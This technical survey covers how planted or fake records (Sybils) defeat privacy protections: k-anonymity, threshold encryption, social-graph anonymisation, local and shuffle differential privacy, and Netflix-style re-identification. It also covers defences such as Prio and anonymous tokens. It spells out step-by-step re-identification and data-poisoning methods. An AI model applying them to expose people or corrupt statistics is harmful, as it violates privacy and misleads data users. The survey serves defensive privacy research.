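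Google has dropped FLoC, and its engineers have since acknowledged the general problem. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a Google system that collects encrypted data from people's devices and publishes only totals. They plan an option to release a group's figures only if at least k devices contributed. They warn that "fabricated inputs can boost the apparent size of a group", and consider the option suitable only for customers who trust whoever runs the server. By default, the system uses differential privacy, which does not depend on how many members of a group are real.

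Cheu and colleagues also give an example in which planted records reveal a person through a setting instead of a published group. The system limits how many groups one person can count towards, and it could set this limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of groups per person. Alice belongs either to a group called "normal" or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". The attacker mixes her record with 82 invented people who belong to one group and 17 who belong to two. In ascending order, the 83rd value is then 1 if Alice belongs to one group and 2 if she belongs to two. Because the limit would reveal whether she belongs to "embarrassing", the system adds randomness when choosing it.

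Median cuts are vulnerable to the same attack. If an attacker adds equal numbers of invented 20-year-olds and 90-year-olds around one real patient, the cut falls exactly at the patient's age.

Encryption doesn't solve the problem either. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for collecting usage data in which the server can decrypt a value only after at least κ users have sent it (κ plays the role of k). Each user's message includes one share of the key, and reconstructing the key takes κ shares. An attacker who guesses the value a victim sent can send κ − 1 copies of it, and the server can then decrypt the victim's message, including any additional data the victim attached.

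Davidson and colleagues state that they are not trying to prevent Sybil attacks, which they call "an unavoidable consequence of building any threshold aggregation system". Their design limits the time available for an attack and leaves it to other measures, such as identity checks, to keep fake users out. This seems like the right approach, because a rule that counts messages can't establish how many people sent them.

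### Fake accounts in published graphs

A social network that shares its data with researchers may publish a graph of who is connected to whom, with random labels in place of names. An attacker who joins the network before publication can create a pattern of connections and then look for it in the published graph. Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg introduced this attack in 2007. According to *Robust active attacks on social graphs* (Mauw, Ramírez-Cruz and Trujillo-Rasua, 2018), the number of fake accounts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. That means about 8 accounts for a network of 200 people and roughly 20 for a million.

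The attacker first connects her fake accounts to one another in a pattern that is unlikely to occur anywhere else. She then connects each victim to a different subset of the fake accounts, which serves as the victim's fingerprint. Eight accounts have 255 non-empty subsets, enough to give everyone in a network of 200 a different one. When the graph comes out, she searches for her pattern, identifies her own accounts, and uses the fingerprints to find the victims. She can then see, for example, whether two of them are friends. The attack assumes that victims accept connections from strangers, and some won't.

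The original attack looks for an exact match, so it fails if the holder adds a single connection between two of the fake accounts. Several studies found that a little random noise could defeat it, and researchers largely stopped worrying about such attacks.

Mauw and colleagues show that this was a mistake, because the attacker can look for the closest match instead. Suppose she has fake accounts 1, 2 and 3, and connects victim E to accounts 2 and 3 and victim F to account 1. After the holder adds noise, one user in the published graph is connected only to account 2, and another is connected to accounts 1 and 2. Neither matches a fingerprint exactly, but the first differs from E's by one connection and from F's by two, and the second is closer to F's, so she can still tell them apart. This works as long as the noise changes each fingerprint by less than half the smallest difference between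 any two of them, so the attacker picks fingerprints that are as different from each other as possible.

They tested both attacks on random graphs of 200 people with eight fake accounts, using 10,000 graphs at each of 20 densities. The holder added noise by picking 1% of all possible pairs of users, then connecting the unconnected pairs and disconnecting the rest. This stopped the original attack completely, but the robust version still succeeded with a probability of about 0.6. Success means identifying every victim, so the chance of finding at least one may well be higher. The noise was also larger than 1% suggests, because it amounts to 215 changes and the sparsest graphs had only about 1,000 connections to begin with.

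Some defences are designed specifically for this attack. They aim to make a graph (k, ℓ)-anonymous, which means that an attacker with up to ℓ fake accounts can't distinguish any user from at least k − 1 others by their distances to those accounts. The available methods guarantee this only against a very small number of fake accounts. They had seemed to work against larger numbers because they changed the graph enough to prevent an exact match. Mauw and colleagues found that the robust attack was fully effective against all three methods they tested. Software that detects fake accounts may not help much, since even the best detection methods aim to limit fake accounts to roughly the logarithm of the number of users, which is enough for the attack.

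Publishing a new version of the graph every few months makes re-identification easier. Analysts want each user to keep the same label so that they can follow changes, but consistent labels also help the attacker. She can rule out any candidate for one of her accounts that was in the graph before she created that account. Chen, Këpuska and colleagues (2019), in *Active Re-identification Attacks on Periodically Released Dynamic Social Graphs*, simulated an attack that uses this kind of information, with noise equal to 0.5% of the connections added at each release. It succeeded two to three times as often as the robust attack on single graphs, and its success rate stayed above 50% in slowly growing networks.

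Adding more noise gave only limited protection. With 2% noise per release, the attack still succeeded more than half the time for the first three releases in slowly growing networks. Noise also accumulates, so even at 1% per release it had altered up to 10% of the connections by the tenth release, and Chen and colleagues considered the data badly damaged by then. The attack succeeded less often in networks that grew quickly, where new connections also dilute the noise.

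Most of these results come from artificial graphs, so the exact success rates may not apply to a particular social network. Before publication, a data holder can get a more relevant figure by adding a few fake accounts to a private copy of the real graph, anonymising the copy and trying to find the fake accounts' neighbours. The test should use the robust attack, because a little added noise can defeat the original one.

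### Applying the EU's draft guidelines

*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* sets out how the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposes to judge whether data are anonymous. The answer matters to whoever holds the data, because the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, does not cover anonymous data. The guidelines are a draft from July 2026. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, and the final text may differ.

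The draft has three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. No Record Isolation requires that no combination of attribute values in the data be unique to one individual. According to the EDPB, a holder can generally test this on the data alone.

This is stricter than k-anonymity in one respect, because the combination can include the diagnosis. In Doug's class of five, his is the only row with HIV, so the hospital would notice it and look more closely. But if the attacker plants ten lawyers (four with flu, four with asthma and two with HIV), every row has at least one duplicate, and the class appears to meet the criterion. It actually fails, because Doug is the only real person with that combination, but the released table doesn't show this.

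The No Inference criterion should catch the problem, because it covers conclusions that someone draws by combining the release with other information, such as the attacker's list of her planted records. One test the EDPB suggests is to compare the release with a version that leaves out the person's record. Without Doug's record, there are two HIV rows instead of three, and the attacker learns nothing about his health. Her conclusion therefore depends on his record, so the release fails.

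The hospital will get this result only if it thinks to test for an attacker who planted records. The draft warns that assessors may make this type of mistake, wrongly concluding that data are anonymous because they don't know what means of identification someone has.

The draft also requires the likelihood of re-identification to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, and a re-identification technique can count as successful even if it identifies only one of them. A low η is therefore not much of a defence, because four planted records out of 20,000 (an η of 0.02%) could be enough to expose Doug.

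The likelihood that somebody would plant the records matters more, since the law considers only the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A hospital that checks every patient's identity and logs every edit has a good argument that the risk is insignificant. A website with open sign-up would struggle to make the same argument, because anyone can easily add ten false records. The EDPB expects holders to document how they anonymised and tested their data. For a k-anonymous release, that documentation should include how the holder verified that the people in each class exist.

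## Checking statistics protected by random noise

The attacker who planted four invented lawyers around Doug could read his diagnosis from a 5-anonymous table. Suppose the hospital instead publishes the number of male lawyers aged 38 who have HIV, plus Laplace noise at ε = 1. None of her four records has HIV, so the attacker knows that the true count is 1 if Doug has it and 0 if he doesn't. But under differential privacy, any published figure is at most 2.72 times as likely in one case as in the other. If she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Doug has HIV, the figure can raise this to about 40% at most. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 22%.

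Planting more records wouldn't help her, since the guarantee holds however many false records the table contains.

The guarantee can fail if the hospital uses the data to choose its settings without protecting that choice with noise too. For example, if the hospital publishes the total of its patients' bills, it needs a ceiling C on each bill, because otherwise one huge bill could change the total by any amount. It counts every bill above C as C, which is known as clipping, and adds noise in proportion to C. If C is the largest bill, and the hospital publishes the noise level so that analysts can work out a margin of error, it reveals the exact amount of that bill. Setting C to a percentile of the bills is no safer, as the example of Alice's groups showed.

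A ceiling taken from the data also lets an attacker ruin the release. If the largest genuine bill is $100,000, one invented bill of $10 million makes the noise 100 times larger. The hospital can avoid these problems by fixing C in advance from public information, or by choosing it with a differentially private method, which uses up part of ε.

### Twenty false stays in a noisy total

Even with a safe ceiling, planted records can make the published figure wrong. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients who stayed 2,000 days in total, and it publishes the total with a ceiling of C = 30 days and ε = 1. The Laplace noise has a scale of C/ε and a standard deviation of √2 × C/ε, or about 42 days. An attacker who plants 20 patients with stays of 30 days or more adds 20C = 600 days, which is about 14 standard deviations of the noise.

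An attacker who plants m records can shift the total by mC, which is mε/√2 standard deviations. Lowering the ceiling to C = 10 reduces the shift to 200 days, but the hospital then undercounts every genuine stay longer than 10 days. A smaller ε doesn't reduce the shift in days. At ε = 0.1, the 20 false patients still add 600 days, but this is only 1.4 standard deviations, so an analyst could easily mistake it for noise.

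Clipping does put some limit on the damage, but estimators designed to be both private and robust can do better than a clipped total.

### A limit on what m records can do

The definition of differential privacy covers a change to one record, but it also implies a weaker limit for several. Let D₀ be the genuine table, and let the attacker alter one record at a time to produce D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₘ. Each step changes the probability of any set of outputs S by a factor of at most e^ε, so

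Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(mε) × Pr[M(Dₘ) ∈ S].

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing m records can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(mε). This property is called group privacy because it limits what a release reveals about a family of m people, or about one patient with m records. It also limits an attacker who plants m records, since she can multiply the probability of the result she wants by no more than the same factor.

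| Planted records | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.72 | 22,026 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 22,026 | about 10^43 |

Suppose the noise alone has a 0.1% chance of putting the wrong district at the top of a hepatitis ranking. At ε = 0.1, ten planted records can raise this to at most 0.27%. At ε = 1, the limit for ten records exceeds 100%, so it is useless.

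Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use group privacy to limit how far an attacker can steer a model. They score each possible model by how far it is from what the attacker wants. If the average score is J when the data are clean, altering m records can't bring it below e^(−mε) × J. To divide the average score by τ, the attacker must therefore alter at least (ln τ)/ε records, rounded up. At ε = 0.1, halving it takes at least 7 records and cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47. At ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 5.

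These minimums don't grow with the dataset. In a table of a million records, the guarantee can't rule out an attack using 47 of them (an η of about 0.005%). The common relaxation with a margin of error δ is weaker still. If the clean cost is half its maximum, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, an attacker who alters 86 records might bring the cost to zero, which is impossible under strict differential privacy.

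Attackers seem to need to alter more records than the theory requires. Ma and colleagues attacked a model trained with ε = 0.1 on 317 artificial data points, but altering ten of them had little effect. On real records of 310 orthopaedic patients, altering up to 100 pushed the model towards labelling a chosen group of ten abnormal patients as normal. None of their attacks reached the theoretical limit, either because the limit is loose or because better attacks exist. A data holder who relies on differential privacy to stop poisoning should expect it to work only when ε is small and the attacker can alter only a few records.

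### Sybils that don't randomise

Under local differential privacy, planted records can do far more damage. Suppose a browser company wants to know which of 100 home pages people use, without learning any one person's page. It could use k-ary randomised response, which extends the coin-flipping scheme to more than two answers. Here d will stand for the number of possible answers, since k already has another meaning. Each browser sends the true answer with probability p and each of the other answers with probability q, where

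p = e^ε/(d − 1 + e^ε) and q = 1/(d − 1 + e^ε).

With d = 100 and ε = 1, p is 2.67% and q is 0.98%, so almost every report is false. If a share f of people use a page, the expected share of reports naming it is q + f(p − q). A company that sees a share s therefore estimates f as (s − q)/(p − q). Dividing by p − q, which is only 1.69%, multiplies any excess in the share of reports by about 59.

A Sybil can skip the randomisation and always send the answer the attacker wants. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, worked out the effect. Suppose Sybils make up a share η of all participants and promote r target answers, which a combined share f of genuine participants hold. The share of reports that name a target is then

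(1 − η)(rq + f(p − q)) + η.

Subtracting rq and dividing by p − q gives the company's estimate of the combined share, (1 − η)f + η(1 − rq)/(p − q). Subtracting f and substituting for p and q gives the attacker's gain:

η(1 − f) + η(d − r)/(e^ε − 1).

The first term is what the Sybils would gain in a plain count of true answers. The second term comes only from the randomisation and grows with the number of possible answers.

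Suppose 100,000 browsers send reports and 1,000 of them are Sybils promoting one page, which 1% of the genuine users have. The genuine browsers send about 990 reports naming that page, nearly all from people who don't use it. The Sybils send another 1,000, which raises the page's share of reports from 1% to 1.99%. The company's estimate has a random error of only about two percentage points, but it rises from 1% to nearly 60%.

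Sybils have much less effect if they lie about their home page but then randomise like everyone else. They would name the page about 27 times instead of 1,000, for a gain of about one point.

The company could reduce the damage by switching to optimised unary encoding, in which each browser sends a list of d bits, one for each page. The bit for the true page is 1 with probability 1/2, and each of the others is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), or 27% at ε = 1. The attacker's gain is η(2r − f) + 2ηr/(e^ε − 1), which doesn't depend on d. For one target page and ε = 1, this scheme is safer whenever there are at least five possible answers.

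The next table gives the gain, in percentage points, for an answer promoted by Sybils who make up 1% of participants. There are 100 possible answers, and the promoted one has a true share of 1%. In a plain count, the gain would be 0.99 points.

| ε | k-ary randomised response | Optimised unary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 154 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 59 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

(A gain can exceed 100 points because the formula doesn't force the estimates to lie between 0 and 100%.)

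### Why stronger privacy helps the attacker

The gains in the table are larger at smaller ε because stronger privacy makes genuine reports more random. The company has to scale up the weak pattern that remains, which also scales up the Sybils' reports by the same factor.

No choice of scheme can avoid this completely. Suppose a million people answer a yes-or-no question under randomised response with ε = 0.1, and the truth is an even split. If 10,000 of them are Sybils that always send yes, the company will receive about 505,000 yeses. It would receive about the same number from a million honest people if the true answer were yes for 60% of them. The two sets of messages look almost identical, so no analysis can reliably tell a 50% population with 1% Sybils from an honest 60% population.

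Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this applies to every scheme in which participants send their reports in a single round. For a yes-or-no question, no such scheme can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

(1/ε) × (1/√n + η).

As in the contamination model without privacy, collecting more data shrinks only the first term, but the second term is now η/ε instead of η. The proof shows that every private way of reporting a yes or no is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing, so an attack on randomised response works on all of these methods. Cheu and colleagues point out that applying robust statistics to the messages therefore cannot prevent this error either.

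With d possible answers, the total error over all of them can reach the order of η√d/ε. An attacker can make the results worthless once η reaches about ε/√d. For 10,000 possible answers and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.1% of participants. These order-of-magnitude estimates leave out constants and logarithms, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting exact errors.

Schemes that are equally accurate when everyone is honest can differ greatly in how much manipulation they allow. The simplest extension of randomised response, in which each participant sends a bit for every possible answer, allows about √d times more manipulation than necessary, where d is the number of possible answers. With 10,000 answers, that is a factor of 100. The most resistant schemes use public random numbers to cut each report to a single bit. For instance, a company collecting data on browser home pages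 could assign each browser a random half of the possible pages and have it report only whether its home page is among them.

Sybils' reports don't weaken the privacy of honest participants, whose devices still randomise their own answers. But an attacker may be able to weaken a person's privacy by altering their true value before the device randomises it. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes such an attack on a scheme that assumes every value lies between agreed limits α and β. Suppose a device sends a single bit, which is 1 with a probability that rises from 27% at α to 73% at β. If the attacker pushes a value of α far enough below the range, that probability falls to zero, so a 1 would prove that the person's value was not α. The proposed remedy is for each device to check that its value is within the range before randomising it.

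### Promoted items, shopping baskets and friendships

Cao and colleagues tested their attack on one artificial dataset and two real ones: fire alarm calls in San Francisco and the cities recorded in US census data. Many companies want only a list of the most popular items, so the main test was whether Sybils could get unpopular items onto that list. At η = 5%, the attack put ten randomly chosen items into the top 15 on all three datasets. Sybils that lied but followed the protocol couldn't get any items into the top 20, even at η = 10%.

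The census data had 389,894 genuine participants, so an η of 5% means about 20,500 Sybils. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which phone-verified Google accounts cost between $0.03 and $0.50 each. At those prices, the attack would have cost roughly $600 to $10,000.

Protocols for finding items that often occur together, such as products in a shopping basket, are harder to attack because they use several rounds and the attacker has to change a ranking of combinations. But *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Frequent Itemset Mining Protocols* (Tong, Niu and colleagues, 2024) shows that each round also gives the attacker another opportunity. A typical protocol first chooses its settings, then draws up a shortlist of candidates, then ranks them. Sybils can crowd genuine candidates off the shortlist with weak ones, then promote the weak ones in the final ranking.

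Fake participants, or Sybils, can even influence which randomisation scheme a protocol uses. The SVIM protocol chooses between two schemes according to the 90th percentile of basket sizes. With 100 candidates and ε = 1, it uses one scheme if that percentile is three items or fewer and the other if it is higher. Suppose 8% of genuine participants have more than three items. If 3% of all participants are Sybils that claim large baskets, about 10.8% of baskets appear to have more than three items, so the protocol switches schemes. The attacker can then pick whichever scheme gives her Sybils more influence. The full attack, which combines these steps, outperformed four simpler ones on three datasets.

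Graphs can amplify a false report further, because one false friendship can affect many results. Researchers often count triangles, groups of three people who are all connected, to measure how close-knit a network is. A single false link between two people with 50 friends in common creates 50 triangles. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols*, attacked five protocols on four real networks of about 4,000 to 37,000 people. In the standard setting, they controlled 5% of participants, each of whom could change up to 20 entries in a list of friends.

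One of these protocols corrects for the randomisation by giving each reported link a weight of e^ε/(e^ε − 1) and multiplying the weights of the three links in a triangle. At ε = 2, a reported triangle counts as about 1.5 triangles, but at ε = 0.5 it counts as about 16, so three Sybils who claim to know each other can have a large effect. The attack's impact generally fell as ε rose in all five protocols. It was also smaller in protocols that use a second round to ask people about their own friends, because honest participants' true information then dilutes the false links. Han and colleagues tried two simple defences, removing people with suspicious numbers of friends and looking for repeated patterns in the reports, but neither was enough.

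When a network changes over time, the attacker can also choose when to use her Sybils. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that publishes statistics for a series of snapshots of a network. Using all the Sybils in one snapshot has a strong effect but is easier to detect, while spreading them too thinly wastes them. The paper's attack schedules the Sybils to maximise total distortion over all snapshots, and it seriously distorted measures such as how well connected the targeted people were.

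### Detecting Sybils and correcting the estimates

Sybils may be detectable if they all promote the same answers. Under optimised unary encoding at ε = 1, fewer than one in 250,000 genuine reports will have 1s for all of ten particular answers, whereas every report from a Sybil promoting those ten answers will. Cao and colleagues searched for sets of answers that appeared together too often and discarded the reports that contained them. They also tried correcting the estimates without detecting Sybils, by subtracting the lowest estimate from all the others and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

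The table shows the combined gain, in percentage points, of ten promoted answers in the census data, with η = 5% and ε = 1. In local hashing, each participant picks a function that sorts the answers into a few bins and reports a randomised bin.

| Scheme | No defence | Rescaling | Discarding suspicious reports | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-ary randomised response | 272 | 43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
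| Optimised unary encoding | 158 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Local hashing | 118 | 43 | 118 | 43 |

Rescaling makes the results look plausible but leaves the attacker with over 40 points. Detection can work perfectly for unary encoding, but it failed when there were only one or two targets or when η was 0.1% or less. It does not work perfectly for local hashing, where each Sybil searches for a function that puts all the targets in the same bin. With ten targets, a Sybil usually finds a function that works for only some of them, so different Sybils promote different subsets and the telltale combination of ten never becomes common. An attacker can do the same under unary encoding by having each Sybil promote a random subset of the targets.

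Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, found that the number of 1s in each list can also reveal the original attack. To look normal, its Sybils add random 1s to their lists until they have the average number. With 102 answers and ε = 1, that number is exactly 27 for every Sybil. Only about 9% of genuine lists have exactly 27, so an η of 5% raises the share of all lists with 27 to about 13%, producing a visible spike.

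Their new detection method had an F1 score of about 0.8 in most tests, compared with about 0.3 for the earlier method. A score of 1 means that a method catches every Sybil and accuses no genuine participant. But they also designed a stealthier attack in which the number of 1s varies as it does in genuine lists, which makes individual Sybils hard to identify. In response, they developed a test for whether an attack is under way, and it was right in almost every setting they tried. The test is useful to a company that can cancel a release or repeat the survey, but it doesn't recover the true figures.

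Li and colleagues compared several corrections for recovering accurate estimates and found that the most important step was to require that the estimates aren't negative and add up to 100%. This can't help much in the home page example, where the promoted page has an estimate of about 60% and the other 99 have about 0.4% each. Apart from random error, these estimates already meet both conditions.

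An attacker with a single target is the hardest to catch. Under unary encoding, her Sybils can send a 1 for the target and choose every other bit at random with the usual probabilities. Half of the target's genuine supporters send reports like this, so no single report looks suspicious. She still raises the target's estimate by about three percentage points for every 1% of participants she controls.

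### Proving that an answer is valid

A company can avoid most of this amplification if participants don't have to randomise their own answers. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that adds up private answers using several servers run by different organisations. To report a 1, a phone could split it into the random-looking numbers 37 and 65, which add up to 102, or 1 in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 100. The phone sends one number to each of two servers. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two totals together give the number of 1s. The organisations can't learn any individual answer unless they collude.

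Splitting answers between two servers would, on its own, be very easy to poison. A phone could send two numbers that add up to 50, and neither server could detect that it had voted 50 times. Prio therefore requires each phone to send a proof that its answer is valid. For a yes-or-no question, a valid answer x satisfies x × x = x, which is true only of 0 and 1. More complicated rules, such as a range of permitted speeds, require more multiplications. The phone encodes the inputs of all these multiplications in two polynomials, f and g, and their results in a third, h. The servers use their shares to check at a random point that f × g = h, which reveals only whether the answer is valid. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a phone that cheats almost always fails the check.

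A Sybil can therefore change a count by at most one. In the home page example, 1,000 Sybils among 100,000 browsers would gain about one percentage point instead of 59. Sybils can still lie, because the proof shows only that an answer is permitted, not that it is true.

With ordinary randomised response, each phone can change the raw sum of noisy answers by at most one, so Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe it as robust too. But a phone can change the estimate calculated from that sum by much more. In their example, phones flip their answers with a probability of 49%, so the company has to divide by 0.02 to correct for the noise, and a fake phone that always sends yes counts as about 25 real ones.

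The proofs are fast enough for large surveys. With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, compared with 267 times for an earlier type of proof. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, a phone took 26 milliseconds and the servers took under 2 milliseconds per participant.

Prio keeps answers private if at least one server is honest, but its totals are reliable only if every server is honest. It also publishes exact totals, so if every participant except Doug is one of the attacker's Sybils, she can subtract their answers from the total and learn his. The servers can prevent this by adding noise to the total. The result is about as accurate as if a trusted holder of the raw data had added the noise, but nobody has to see that data.

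Valid answers from thousands of fake phones could still distort the total, so a company also needs to limit how many answers each device can send. In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, propose combining Prio with anonymous tokens. A device shows that it is genuine and receives a limited number of tokens, then attaches one to each report. The servers can check that a token is valid but can't trace it to the device. An attacker then has to buy or hijack real devices, which cost far more than accounts.

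The limit has to be tight because each device in this design decides at random whether to take part. Suppose honest phones take part one day in 100, and an attacker makes the 0.1% of phones she controls take part every day. If the tokens allow this, her phones will send about 9% of each day's reports.

### Flooding a shuffled survey

The shuffle model is a compromise between a trusted holder and local randomisation. Participants send their messages through a shuffler, which mixes them so that nobody can tell who sent which. This anonymity lets each person add very little noise. For a yes-or-no count with n participants, the error is of the order of 1/ε, the same as with a trusted holder. Local randomisation gives an error of the order of √n/ε, which is about 1,000 times larger with a million participants.

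*Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to attack such a survey. The first threatens honest participants' privacy, because the noise that hides each of them comes partly from everyone else. If half of the participants are Sybils that add no noise, the protection falls by half. Honest participants can compensate by doubling their own noise, but the designer has to estimate the share of Sybils in advance.

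The second attack ruins the result by flooding the count with false messages. A single attacker can do this because messages are anonymous and some schemes let participants send extra ones as noise. Fixing the number of messages per person, as some schemes do, reveals an attack but not which messages to remove.

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that arranges participants in a tree. The top group contains everyone, the next level splits them into halves, and so on down to individuals. Each group runs the count separately, and the analyst compares each group's result with the sum of the results from the two groups below it. Suppose eight people take part and the top group reports 1,004 yeses, while its two halves report 2 each. The analyst rejects the 1,004 and uses 4. If an attacker also inflates the count in one of the halves, the analyst can apply the same check one level down. At the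 lowest level, each group is one person, so a result of 1,000 yeses would be implausible.

For a fixed ε, the error without an attacker is of the same order as in the original scheme. With one attacker, it grows to the order of log³n, whereas the original scheme's error has no limit. Further attackers increase the tree's error in proportion to their number. But for a million participants, log³n is about 2,600 using natural logarithms, more than the roughly 1,000 for honest local randomisation. Both figures leave out constants, so a company should simulate its own survey before assuming that the tree is better.

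Wang and colleagues also explain that a simpler fix, removing suspicious participants after a trial round, fails if Sybils behave well until the real one. They consider it unrealistic for the shuffler to authenticate participants, though judging by the Apple proposal, a company that controls the devices may be able to do so. An earlier scheme for estimating how common each answer is uses anonymous signatures to filter out extra messages, and its error stays on the order of log n even under attack.

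### How far a published figure could be wrong

Someone judging a noisy statistic can work backwards from the published figure. If a fraction η of the reports come from Sybils, each with weight w in the estimate, and f is the share among honest respondents, the published share is (1 − η)f + ηw. When the Sybils all promote a single answer, w is 1 in a count with validity proofs. At ε = 1, it is about 3.2 for optimised unary encoding and about 59 for k-ary randomised response with 100 possible answers.

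Suppose a company reports that 12% of its users have a certain app. Leaving random error aside, the true share could be as low as this:

| Share of Sybils (η) | Count with validity proofs | Optimised unary encoding | k-ary randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0% |
| 3% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0% |

An attacker has less power to make an app look unpopular. Under unary encoding, a Sybil that never sends a 1 for the app has a weight of about −1.2, so with η = 1% the true share could be at most 13.3%.

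To make this calculation, an outsider needs to know the scheme, the value of ε, the number of possible answers and a plausible range for η. A company that publishes only ε leaves out most of what determines how easily someone could have manipulated its figures.

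## Adding false records on purpose to protect privacy

Randomised response protects people by making many of their answers false. Some people try the same idea on their own by adding false activity to their records, and some data holders add false records to a dataset before releasing it. False records added for privacy are usually called decoys.

### Fake searches and fake clicks

TrackMeNot is a browser extension that sends made-up searches to a search engine in the background, ten an hour by default. It starts with phrases from news feeds and lists of popular searches, and gradually replaces them with phrases from the search results. It can also send a burst of searches after a real one and follow some of the links in the results.

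*TrackMeNot* (2011), a paper by the tool's designers, sets the limited goal of preventing a search engine from distinguishing a user's real searches from fake ones. The search engine can still identify the user. In the easier version of this goal, it can also identify the user's broad interests, and only the exact searches within each topic stay hidden.

AdNauseam does something similar with advertisements. It hides them from the user and clicks on them in the background, so that advertising companies can't tell what the user is interested in. Howe and Nissenbaum write in *Engineering Privacy and Protest* that their tool clicks on advertisements instead of just blocking them because a blocker protects only its user, while false clicks also make the companies' data on everyone less valuable. They also intended the clicks as a protest. Advertisers generally pay for each click, so they may have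 to pay for the false ones too, and Howe and Nissenbaum hope the resulting mistrust will push the industry to change.

### Finding one person among 480,000 film viewers

The main objection to these tools is that a few true facts can identify a person, however many false ones surround them. The best-known evidence comes from Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. An intruder who knows a few of the films that Alice rated, perhaps from a chat at work, can look for her record as follows:

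1. Give each film the intruder knows about a weight of 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it), so that rare films count for more.
2. For each record in the dataset, multiply the film's weight by e^(−s/1.5) + e^(−t/30), where s is the difference in stars and t the difference in days between the record and what the intruder believes. A record without the film gets nothing for it.
3. Add up the results for all the known films to get the record's score.
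4. Accept the record with the highest score only if it beats the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise, conclude that there is no match.

With natural logarithms, a perfect match on a film with 100 ratings adds 0.43 to the score. If the intruder has the rating wrong by one star and the date wrong by two weeks, the match still adds 0.25, more than the 0.17 for a perfect match on a film with 100,000 ratings.

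| What the intruder knows | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, two of them wrong, without dates | 84% |
| Two ratings, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |

These rates come from simulated intruders, who received facts from the records themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried to match the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb to the records. They found very strong matches for two users, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate, but had no way to confirm either. The sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an intruder could find.

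If Alice adds false ratings to her record, her score doesn't fall, because the method looks only at films the intruder knows about. Her decoys could still mislead an intruder who learns about one of them and takes it for a real rating, but the method tolerates a few such mistakes. Otherwise, decoys can hide her record only if other people's records also start to match what the intruder knows. Suppose a wrong record agrees with each known fact 10% of the time, independently. On average, only 0.005 wrong records out of 480,000 would then match all of eight known facts. If every subscriber added enough decoys to raise the 10% to 20%, the intruder would need only four more facts to keep the average that low.

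Altering the genuine ratings is another option. Netflix said it had done this, but Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the records of two acquaintances and found at most 1 of 306 ratings changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other. Their study therefore didn't test the method against a heavily altered release. Schneier (2007), in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't*, judged that removing some of the data or changing the dates would have made the matching only slightly harder. Large enough changes would defeat it but also make the data useless for recommending films. In their retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019), Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that any dataset with hundreds of facts about each person is inherently vulnerable, and that privacy should rest on provable guarantees.

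Decoys can still protect Alice after an intruder has found her record. If half of the films in it are false, the intruder can infer little about her from one film about a religion or an illness. TrackMeNot is designed to provide this kind of protection, which lasts only as long as nobody can tell the decoys from the real entries.

### Separating real searches from decoys

In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena tested whether a search engine could tell a person's real searches from the false ones that TrackMeNot generates. They took 60 people's searches from logs AOL published in 2006 and replayed one month of them through browsers running TrackMeNot. They then trained standard classifiers on each person's searches from the previous two months and on a week of TrackMeNot's output.

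The classifiers identified 49% of the real searches on average and, according to the paper, misclassified 0.02% of the decoys as real. The paper's results for different types of user suggest that the error rate for decoys is nearer 0.08%, which is still very low. If someone makes 30 searches in a month while TrackMeNot sends 7,200, the search engine would correctly identify about 15 of the real searches and misclassify between one and six decoys as real.

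The 49% probably overstates how well the classifiers would do in practice, since it uses whichever of three did best, and a search engine couldn't know in advance which one that would be. But a search engine may have years of a person's history instead of two months. The results varied widely, from under 10% of real searches for some people to 100% for others.

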